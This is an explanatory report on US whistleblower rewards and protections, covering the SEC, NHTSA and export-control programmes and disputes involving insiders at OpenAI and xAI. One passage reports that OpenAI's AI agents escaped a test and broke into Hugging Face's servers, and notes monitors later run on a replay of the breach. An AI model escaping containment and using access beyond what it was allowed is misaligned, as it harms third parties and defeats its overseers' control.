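Award rules have also changed with the party in power. In 2022, under a Democratic chair, the SEC proposed to undo restrictions adopted during Trump's first term, and a Republican commissioner called the effort "an imprudent use of our resources" (Carlton Fields' *SEC Whistleblower Proposals Continue Reversal of Trump-Era Rules*). Under the current rules, the agency may not lower a whistleblower's percentage just because the award would be large. Someone who reports today can't be sure how generous an award will be, because commissioners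 with a different view might set it five years from now.

The clearest change of 2026 came at a smaller agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and has its own award programme. In June it proposed adopting the SEC's 30 percent presumption for awards of up to $5 million, according to Cohen Milstein's *CFTC Proposes Amendments to Whistleblower Award Determinations* (2026). It has since approved the rule. Between July and September the CFTC awarded more than $150 million to ten people, according to headlines collected by Newsroom America, nearly as much as the SEC awarded in the whole fiscal year.

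### Digital Realty v. Somers

Paul Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty, a property company that owns data centres. He told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. When he sued under Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, the company argued that he wasn't a whistleblower because he had not told the SEC.

The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the company in 2018. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a violation "to the Commission". The SEC (2011) had adopted a rule under the Act that also protected people who reported only inside their company, but the Court held that the agency could not override the statute's definition.

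The National Law Review points out that people who report only internally therefore lose double back pay, the six-year time limit and the right to go straight to court. They may still have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if they file it within 180 days, a deadline Somers had missed.

What an employee recovers can thus depend on the order in which she reports. Suppose an accountant tells her manager about a suspected fraud on Tuesday and is fired on Wednesday. If she had sent the SEC a written tip on Monday, she could sue for double back pay, even if the company didn't know about the tip and fired her for what she told her manager. If she had planned to contact the SEC on Thursday, she would be limited to the remedies under Sarbanes-Oxley.

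A careful lawyer will therefore tell a whistleblower to contact the SEC before she raises the problem at work, or at the same time. NYU warns that this weakens companies' internal compliance programmes. British regulators feared that rewards would lead employees to bypass those programmes, but here the rules on retaliation create that incentive.

The SEC's award rules encourage employees to report internally first. An employee who does so may earn a larger award, and if she takes the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats it as though it had arrived on the day of her internal report. But if her employer dismisses her before she contacts the SEC, she has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank.

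In July 2019 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 12 for a bill to close the gap by protecting internal reports. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that such protections might encourage frivolous employment lawsuits and "excessive internal reporting". The bill did not become law.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced another version in March 2025, which would protect people who report misconduct to a supervisor and require faster decisions on awards (Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley, Warren Seek to Strengthen SEC Whistleblower Program*). By June 2026 it was still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to wtfvote.us (*SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025*).

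### Rule 21F-17 and agreements that discourage reporting

An award is of little use to an employee who believes her contract forbids her to contact the SEC. Rule 21F-17 therefore prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. Under the rule, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, SEC staff also do not need permission from a company's lawyers to talk to an employee who has contacted them.

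The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. The company had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined or dismissed if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from speaking. KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower.

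The review *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* found that later cases have often concerned the agreements employees sign when they leave. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, in part for requiring departing employees to confirm that they had not filed complaints with any government agency before it would release their deferred pay. An employee who had secretly gone to the SEC would have had to lie, reveal her report or give up the money.

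The rule also protects people outside the company. The SEC has fined a brokerage and two investment advisers for impeding their own clients from reporting. Bishop observes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the wording seems to apply to anyone. The rule covers private companies as well as public ones.

In many of these cases, the SEC acted when there was only a possibility that an agreement would deter someone from reporting (Troutman (2025)). If an agreement does keep an employee quiet, the SEC will probably never hear from her, so it would miss the worst cases if it had to find a silenced employee before acting. Companies may think it unfair to pay a penalty for wording that did no harm, but they can comply easily by adding a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement stops the employee from reporting to a government agency or accepting an award.

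However, the protection covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it does not free an employee to give the same information to a newspaper or to an agency that deals with AI safety. In 2024 whistleblowers used the rule to challenge OpenAI's agreements in a complaint to the SEC (see the section on insiders at OpenAI and xAI).

### What an employee of an AI developer can report

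The SEC pays for information about violations of securities law, and the most likely violation at an AI developer is misleading investors. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, an employee who reports only that the model is dangerous cannot claim an award. She may be able to claim one if she can show that the company gave its false test results to people who were buying its shares.

The false statement must concern something that would matter to a reasonable investor. Specific claims are the easiest to challenge. If a developer tells investors that an outside laboratory tested its model and found no serious weaknesses, an employee with the laboratory's real report can prove the claim false. A promise to "take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove. If the company tells investors frankly that its model could help criminals attack power grids, it has not misled them about that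 danger, however serious it is.

Private companies can commit securities fraud too. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers were completing them by hand. An employee can therefore report securities fraud to the SEC before her company lists its shares.

But the programme becomes more useful to AI insiders as their employers go public. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and main risks in a formal filing and then report regularly to investors. Employees can compare these statements with what they know. For instance, if a developer tells investors that it tightly controls access to its most capable model, an engineer who knows that hundreds of people can copy it may have something to report. Going public also brings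 employees under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The size of an award depends on how much money the SEC collects, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, which was too little to qualify for an award. If a small developer paid a similar sum for lying about a failed safety test, its whistleblower would get nothing. If a large developer told the same lie while raising billions of dollars and paid $100 million, its whistleblower would receive between $10 million and $30 million.

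## Rewards for reporting safety defects and smuggled chips

Congress has also used the SEC's model to pay for warnings about physical danger. Under a 2015 law, insiders in the car industry can earn 10 to 30 percent of the fines a company pays for hiding a safety defect. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share to people who report AI chips smuggled past US export controls. Under either scheme, the insider gets money only if the government has collected a fine for a violation.

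### The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act

Congress passed the car law in December 2015, after General Motors took about ten years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, runs the programme.

Fewer people are eligible for the auto safety reward program than for the SEC's. A whistleblower must be an employee or contractor of a carmaker, a parts supplier or a dealership, so an independent mechanic who keeps finding the same cracked brake part can't claim an award. The information must concern a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to report such a problem, and the problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. The fines must exceed $1 million.

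A manufacturer does not necessarily break the law by building a car with a dangerous defect, but it does if it identifies a safety defect and fails to tell NHTSA within five working days or to recall the cars. An engineer who reports a danger that her company is hiding is therefore also reporting a violation, while the AI employee in Bullock and Arnold's example may not be able to report one.

The Act also expects insiders to tell their employer. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, an insider who doesn't use it, or at least try to, loses the award unless one of these exceptions applies:

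- She reasonably believed that an internal report would lead to retaliation.
- She reasonably believed that the company already knew about the problem, or that someone had already reported it or was investigating it.
- The government waives the condition for good cause.

The SEC encourages internal reports but does not require them. Requiring them makes more sense for car defects than for fraud, because an honest manufacturer can start a recall within days of hearing about a bad part, whereas a manager who is faking the accounts will use the warning to destroy evidence. A dishonest manufacturer, though, learns from the report whom to suspect. The exceptions solve much of this problem, because by the time a defect is worth hiding, several people at the company usually know about it.

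The Act pays awards out of fines, so an insider who prevents an accident without exposing any concealment gets nothing. Suppose an engineer tells her manager on Monday that a brake part is cracking, and by Friday the company has told NHTSA and begun recalling 200,000 cars. She may have saved lives, but nobody has broken the law, so there is no fine and no award. If the company had ignored her for a year and then paid a $20 million fine, she could have received between $2 million and $6 million. This rule spares the government from paying informers when companies act on warnings, but it gives an engineer who wants the money a reason to hope that her manager ignores her.

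Congress told NHTSA to write detailed rules for the programme within 18 months, by June 2017. NHTSA still had no final rules in November 2021 (Schweller, 2021, *Hyundai Whistleblower Receives First Ever Auto Safety Whistleblower Award*). It issued them in December 2024, nine years after the Act. In the meantime it could pay awards, but insiders had little basis for predicting how it would judge a claim.

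### Kim Gwang-ho and the Hyundai engines

NHTSA made its first award to Kim Gwang-ho, a safety engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented him, says Hyundai and its affiliate Kia hid a defect that made engines stall at high speed and catch fire. The companies had carried out a limited recall in 2015.

In 2016 Kim flew to Washington with an internal report by Hyundai's quality control team and told NHTSA that the company was not doing enough about the defect, according to Posky (2021), in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*. The report was valuable because it showed what Hyundai's own staff knew about the problem, which a customer reporting an engine failure could not have shown. The report would also have helped him under the exception for problems the company already knows about.

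Eighteen months after the 2015 recall, Hyundai and Kia recalled another 1.2 million vehicles for the same problem, including models they had originally said were unaffected (Associated Press (2021)). NHTSA opened an investigation and, in November 2020, reached settlements called consent orders with both companies. The orders set out NHTSA's finding that the companies had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given the agency inaccurate information about the defects. Kia denied the allegations but said it wanted to avoid a long legal fight.

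The two companies agreed to penalties of $210 million and paid $81 million of that in cash, according to Nicodemus of Compliance Week. They had to spend another $56 million on safety measures. NHTSA deferred the remaining $73 million, which the companies would owe only if they broke the settlement.

| | Amount | 30 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the government | $81 million | $24.3 million |
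| Required spending on safety | $56 million | $16.8 million |
| Deferred penalty | $73 million | $21.9 million |
| Total | $210 million | $63 million |

In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million, the most the law allowed. The award was 30 percent of the cash collected but less than 12 percent of the $210 million in announced penalties. Safety spending probably did more for drivers than a payment to the Treasury would have, but each dollar NHTSA took as safety spending instead of cash reduced Kim's award by 30 cents. An insider who reads about a penalty of that size could easily overestimate the reward.

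Kim waited about five years for the award. At the 10 percent borrowing cost used in earlier examples, $24.3 million paid after five years is worth about $15 million at the start. If NHTSA had used its discretion to choose the minimum percentage, he would have received $8.1 million, which is $16.2 million less.

The case also shows that an insider abroad can receive a reward. The car safety law bans retaliation, and workers take complaints to OSHA, as they do under Sarbanes-Oxley. But an American agency has little power to make a company in Seoul give an engineer his job back, while it can pay him out of a fine that the company's American business has paid.

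Kim's award is the only one on NHTSA's list, whereas the SEC rewards dozens of people a year. The long wait for rules and the narrow eligibility may be partly why. Large fines for late recalls are also much rarer than large fines for securities fraud. One case can't show whether the programme brings in more warnings, but it does show that a single engineer with the right document can help the government collect $81 million.

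### Why export officials need insiders

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the controls. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a think tank brief in favour of rewards, describes BIS's ability to enforce them as "seriously lacking".

Lawfare describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reported a violation only after an outside research firm, TechInsights, examined a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei and found that TSMC appeared to have made it. By then, millions of chips had gone to China. An employee who had noticed something wrong with the orders could have warned officials much earlier.

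BIS also has trouble punishing the violations it finds. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, and the bureau is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil fines unless it has evidence that the company knew about the violation. An insider is often the only person who can supply that evidence. For example, customs officers might find chips in the wrong country, but they would need something like a salesman's messages to show that the company knew the "data centre" it was supplying was an empty office.

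### What the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025, arguing that too many violations "go unreported and undetected" (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025). The version that passed in 2026 covers all violations of the main export control law, not only those involving AI chips (US Senate, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

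Almost any individual could claim a reward, including foreigners and people who have never worked for the company. A warehouse worker in Singapore who photographs relabelled boxes would qualify. The bill excludes federal employees who find the information on the job, and people on any of three US sanctions and export blacklists. The information must be new to the Commerce Department, and the whistleblower must swear to it under penalty of perjury.

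The award would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected. Unlike the SEC programme and the car law, the bill sets no minimum fine. Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 AI chips at $30,000 each to a trading company that secretly ships them to China. The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which in this case is $60 million.

| What happens | Fine collected | Award |
|---|---|---|
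| The server maker pays the maximum | $60 million | $6–18 million |
| The server maker settles | $10 million | $1–3 million |
| BIS fines only the trading company, which has vanished | Nothing | Nothing |
| The government seizes the chips but fines nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

The result in the last row looks like a drafting mistake. Under the bill, the programme should reward people whose information leads to a fine or the forfeiture of property, but the award formula mentions only fines. Someone whose tip stopped $30 million worth of chips at the dock might therefore get nothing, even though that tip would do more for national security than one that led to a fine two years after the chips arrived.

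Awards would come from a new fund, which would receive the fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower. After paying awards, the Commerce Department could spend the fund on running the programme and then on other export enforcement. IAPS expects the programme to pay for itself. That is plausible in the long run, but BIS would have to cover the costs from its existing budget until the first fines arrive.

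The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower every 90 days, but could leave out anything that might compromise the case. Unlike the SEC, it could bar people who repeatedly sent tips that weren't credible, even if they never claimed an award.

### Rules borrowed from securities law

Some parts of the bill are poorly suited to smuggling cases. People who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work are normally ineligible for awards, though they are among the employees most likely to notice a suspicious customer. They can still claim an award if they reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier, if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or if going to the government was necessary to prevent "significant financial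 harm".

That last exception suits fraud on investors, but it may not cover a compliance officer who learns that a shipment of chips will leave for China on Friday. She is worried about national security, and the sale may be very profitable for her company. If she waits 120 days to keep her claim to an award, the chips will be gone. Adding the words "or harm to national security" to the exception would solve the problem.

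The bill's ban on retaliation seems to have the same gap that defeated Paul Somers's claim in *Digital Realty*. It lists reports to an employer as protected acts, but it protects only a "whistleblower", which it defines as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary. A court that followed the Supreme Court's reasoning would probably reject a claim from an employee who had told only her manager. An employee who contacted the Commerce Department could sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay.

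Neither remedy is much use to someone who fears criminals more than losing their job. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) had received death threats. Beri and Baker chose well-known cases, so the proportion may be lower among whistleblowers generally, but people who inform on a smuggling ring are probably at greater risk than most. They suggest witness protection and S visas, which let foreign informants stay in the United States, but the bill offers neither.

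How well rewards would work against smugglers also depends on who knows about the smuggling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes in checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Many people handle a large shipment, and a clerk at a freight company may feel no loyalty to the smugglers. Engineers at a Chinese data centre would be much harder to recruit, since informing on it could put them in prison.

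### Where the bill stands

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. A month earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43 to 1 for a companion bill, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The same day, it voted 44 to 0 to raise civil fines for export violations, which would also raise the possible awards.

The House has not passed either version of the reward bill. It was holding the Senate's bill "at the desk", without sending it to a committee, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (wtfvote.us). Congress often attaches measures like this to the annual defence bill, whose text came out on December 8. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes chip measures in that bill on export approvals, chip tracking and sales of chipmaking equipment, but none on rewards.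 If the reward bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A rule, a violation and a collected fine

Carmakers and chip smugglers present different obstacles to anyone hoping for a reward.

| | Car defects | Smuggled chips (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Report safety defects promptly and recall the cars | Do not export controlled chips without a licence |
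| What the insider helps to prove | That the company knew and kept quiet | That the chips went to a forbidden buyer, and that the seller knew |
| Fine needed for an award | More than $1 million | Any amount |
| Main risk to the award | The company acted in time, or the regulator settles for little cash | The violator is abroad or has no money |

A carmaker can't easily avoid a fine because it wants to keep selling cars in the United States, but a trading company set up to move one shipment can disappear. Rewards for reporting smugglers will therefore work best when a large, solvent company somewhere in the supply chain ignored the smuggling.

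Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers, too, receive 10 to 30 percent of the sanction. This is straightforward for export violations because the rules and fines already exist. It would not work for a treaty between governments unless they agreed to pay fines. Otherwise, someone else would have to finance the rewards. It also would not work for a dangerous model that breaks no law.

The car law requires manufacturers to disclose the dangers they find, so regulators did not have to foresee every way an engine could fail. A legislature could deal with the dangerous model in the same way, by requiring AI developers to report serious dangers within a few days of discovering them and fining those that don't. An employee whose company hid a test result showing such a danger could then report a violation even if no rule set a safety standard for the model, though her award would still depend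 on the size of the fine.

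## Insiders at OpenAI and xAI, 2024 to 2026: exit agreements, firings and lawsuits

AI employees who have clashed with their employers over safety since 2024 often had no broken rule to report and no fine from which they could claim a share. Many also had much of their wealth in company shares that they could sell only when the company allowed it.

### The papers OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an exit agreement. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would have indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even over facts that were already public. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even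 though his stake was worth nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism.

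No whistleblower law forced OpenAI to back down. Kokotajlo had resigned, so OpenAI had not fired him for reporting anything, and most of the dangers he wanted to be free to discuss broke no law. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other developer could ask its own staff to sign the same terms. A court might refuse to enforce those terms against a genuine whistleblower, but a departing employee would have to risk her savings to find out.

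According to Sayidali and colleagues, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in March 2026 that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know the agreements can't be enforced.

### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal activity while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Since the law did not help them, they asked AI companies to promise four things:

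- not to ban criticism about risks, or take away vested equity because of it
- to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request, which went furthest, resembles the British rule that a worker may go to a newspaper if she has already reported the problem to her employer or a regulator. But British law adds other conditions, and a tribunal decides whether the worker met them. Under the letter's proposal, each employee would have judged when the company's channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was crucial.

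A month later, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to the Washington Post, they said the company had required employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Such terms would break the SEC's rule against impeding reports, which also applies to private companies. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

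Of the existing laws, this one fitted the problem best, because the SEC can act on an agreement's wording alone. Sayidali and colleagues note that the agency brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The SEC did not penalise OpenAI that year. A penalty of that size would have been about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024. A successful complaint would also not have freed Kokotajlo to warn the public, because the rule protects only communication with the SEC.

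### A safety executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Only weeks earlier she had opposed a product launch as too risky and warned about the safety of children. OpenAI said that these warnings had nothing to do with her leaving. It accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Sayidali and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about the law when they argue that almost no one can prove that this dismissal was retaliation. California's general whistleblower statute uses the contributing-factor standard, so a dismissal within weeks of her report is useful evidence. Much would depend on when the colleague complained about her. The company has a strong defence if the complaint came before she objected to the launch, but a jury might be suspicious of a later one.

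She would first have to show that her warning was a protected disclosure. The California statute covers reports of lawbreaking. Many laws protect children, so she might name one the product would have broken. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, had taken effect that month, but it protects warnings about catastrophes. Sarbanes-Oxley was unlikely to help because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

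### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its parent, SpaceX, on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. According to his lawsuit, as reported in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months. He alleges that he pressed for safeguards on its chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them and abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

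Kim does not blame Musk. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, his lawyers say Ba ignored Musk's direction to follow the law and put safety processes in place. Sparing Musk may be tactful, but it also helps Kim legally, because xAI will find it harder to portray him as an employee who would not accept company policy if he was carrying out the chief executive's instructions.

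xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the suit, so the public has heard mainly Kim's side. A case filed in June would normally still be far from trial at the end of the year.

The cover page of Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) lists four claims under California law: two for retaliation under the Labor Code, one under the Unfair Competition Law, and one for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Peter Petermann, the union agent who refused to lie to a legislative committee, made the public-policy argument in California in 1959.

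Kim's lawyers have tried to present a warning about danger as a report of lawbreaking. They say he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The companies can reply that he predicted violations but did not report one. His case would be stronger if he could show that he told Ba about a particular law that Grok's answers were already breaking.

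One of Kim's more specific allegations is that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that the European Union required for a coding model. This may help Kim's case less than it seems, because the main California statute protects reports about breaches of state, federal and local rules, but not European law. European law gave an engineer in California no remedy either.

Other American laws offered Kim little protection. SB 53 had not taken effect when Ba dismissed him. Neither xAI nor SpaceX was a public company at the time, so he could not rely on Sarbanes-Oxley as a public company's employee. That law also covers subsidiaries, so an xAI engineer who reports a fraud on investors after SpaceX lists its shares would be better protected.

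Kim wants damages, legal fees and the equity he forfeited, according to LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*. A stock market listing would help him here too, because his lawyers could cite a public share price instead of arguing over the value of a private company.

### Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident. On September 12 Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators wider access. On September 29 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed the company to working with an independent evaluator.

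Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They gave their version in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
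|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
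| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI rejects this account. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

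The company reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, writes that the company found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. That would look suspicious to an employer trying to protect its secrets, but it doesn't prove they shared any, since many people who work on security use the setting by habit. If the messages are gone, the researchers may also have lost the best evidence that the chats were harmless.

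Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking a story to the news site The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the story undermined their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say the company never raised it with them.

Koch, who runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for doing so. The dismissals conflict with the promise only if the researchers shared what the company had agreed to share, since a company can welcome auditors and still choose which documents they see. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether they broke a clear rule or one that the company tightened afterwards.

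Existing law probably protected none of them, even if everything they say is true. METR and Redwood are not among the recipients that American whistleblower statutes usually name. Korbak also says that talking to METR was part of his job, which would leave him open to the argument that routine work is not whistleblowing. British law might have covered a disclosure to METR, but only if the researcher met its conditions for telling outsiders.

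NPR reports that Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter calling for this. A statute that protects reports of violations or specific dangers would probably not cover such a call, because it is an opinion about policy. The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for a warning they gave their managers.

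The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. In November the company announced agreements that give METR and three other outside assessors access to the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Employees who answer the assessors' questions frankly still need some protection of their own.

### Questions from Congress

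Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on October 29 about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin counts 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13.

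OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. The Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not issue a subpoena on their own. On the day of the letter, OpenAI reported that it had run its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face breach and that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This report is relevant to the lawmakers' questions about security, but not to those about the dismissals.

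The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left employees' warnings out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Citing the New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that they needed quick tests to keep to the release schedule.

The two employees needed someone to act on their warning, and a ban on retaliation would not have ensured that. In the sum at the start, their p was close to zero as long as the only people who knew were executives with a deadline. Before the breach, an agency that received the same warning could have asked OpenAI to explain its monitoring.

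### Shares that only the employer can turn into money

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. They usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which investors buy shares from staff. The company largely decides when these sales happen, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this control gives the company enormous leverage, because it can make employees sign a broad NDA in return for taking part.

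Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000. She owns $2 million of vested shares and expects another $1.5 million to vest over the next three years. Her employer fires her for making a report. After three months she finds a job with the same salary but no shares. Her old employer leaves her out of its next tender offer, so she has to wait three more years to sell her vested shares. As in the earlier examples, money costs her 10 percent a year.

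| What she loses | Amount | Would back pay cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three months' salary | $75,000 | Yes |
| Shares that had not vested | $1,500,000 | Unsettled |
| Three years' delay in selling her vested shares | About $497,000 | Probably not |
| Total | About $2,072,000 | |

If a court counted only salary, double back pay would give her $150,000, or about 7 percent of her loss. Even if a legislature tripled or quadrupled back pay, most of her loss would remain uncovered. The example also assumes that the share price stays the same. If the company failed while she was waiting to sell, her $2 million would be gone.

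A court compensating her for the unvested shares would have to choose a date on which to value them. Say there were 10,000 of them, worth $150 each when she lost her job, $300 at the next tender offer and $100 by the trial. Her loss would be $1.5 million, $3 million or $1 million, respectively. Sayidali and colleagues worry that judges may call such valuations speculative, especially when the company is private, and they want Congress to list equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

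That would cover a company that cancels shares, as OpenAI threatened to do to Kokotajlo. But a company that leaves someone out of a share sale hasn't cancelled anything, and it can say that it limits every sale and had to exclude some people. To stop this, a statute would also have to mention exclusion from share sales.

Equity also gives a company power over people who have already left. Former employees are often the most willing to talk, since they have no job to protect, but they may depend for years on the company's tender offers to sell their shares. A stock market listing weakens this power because they can sell without the company's permission once any initial ban on selling has expired.

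### What companies have promised in writing

AI companies have answered some of these complaints with their own policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation, describes an anonymous hotline and states that employees may report to government agencies.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they had appeared in some severance agreements and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety measures. Employees could also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and reports about the official in charge of it could go to the board.

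xAI's promise was narrower. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Kim, who lost his job the following month, says that he took his complaints to people inside the company, so the promise would not clearly have covered him. Staff at Google DeepMind come under Google's code of conduct, which forbids retaliation against people who report possible breaches of the law or company policy. Google's parent is a listed company, so they can also use Sarbanes-Oxley if they report a fraud on investors.

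Anthropic's version offered the most to a safety researcher. She could report that the company had broken its own safety rules without identifying a law it had broken, and she could criticise it publicly after she left. OpenAI's policy explains more fully how to make a report. But all four companies still judge their own conduct. After the October dismissals, a research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo, which NPR obtained from the company, that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers believe OpenAI did fire employees for that reason, and the policy gives them no neutral body to settle the dispute.

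An employee can enforce a promise like this only if it amounts to a contract, or if she reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Vague wording makes both harder to show. The company may also be able to withdraw the promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy with no set end date after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits.

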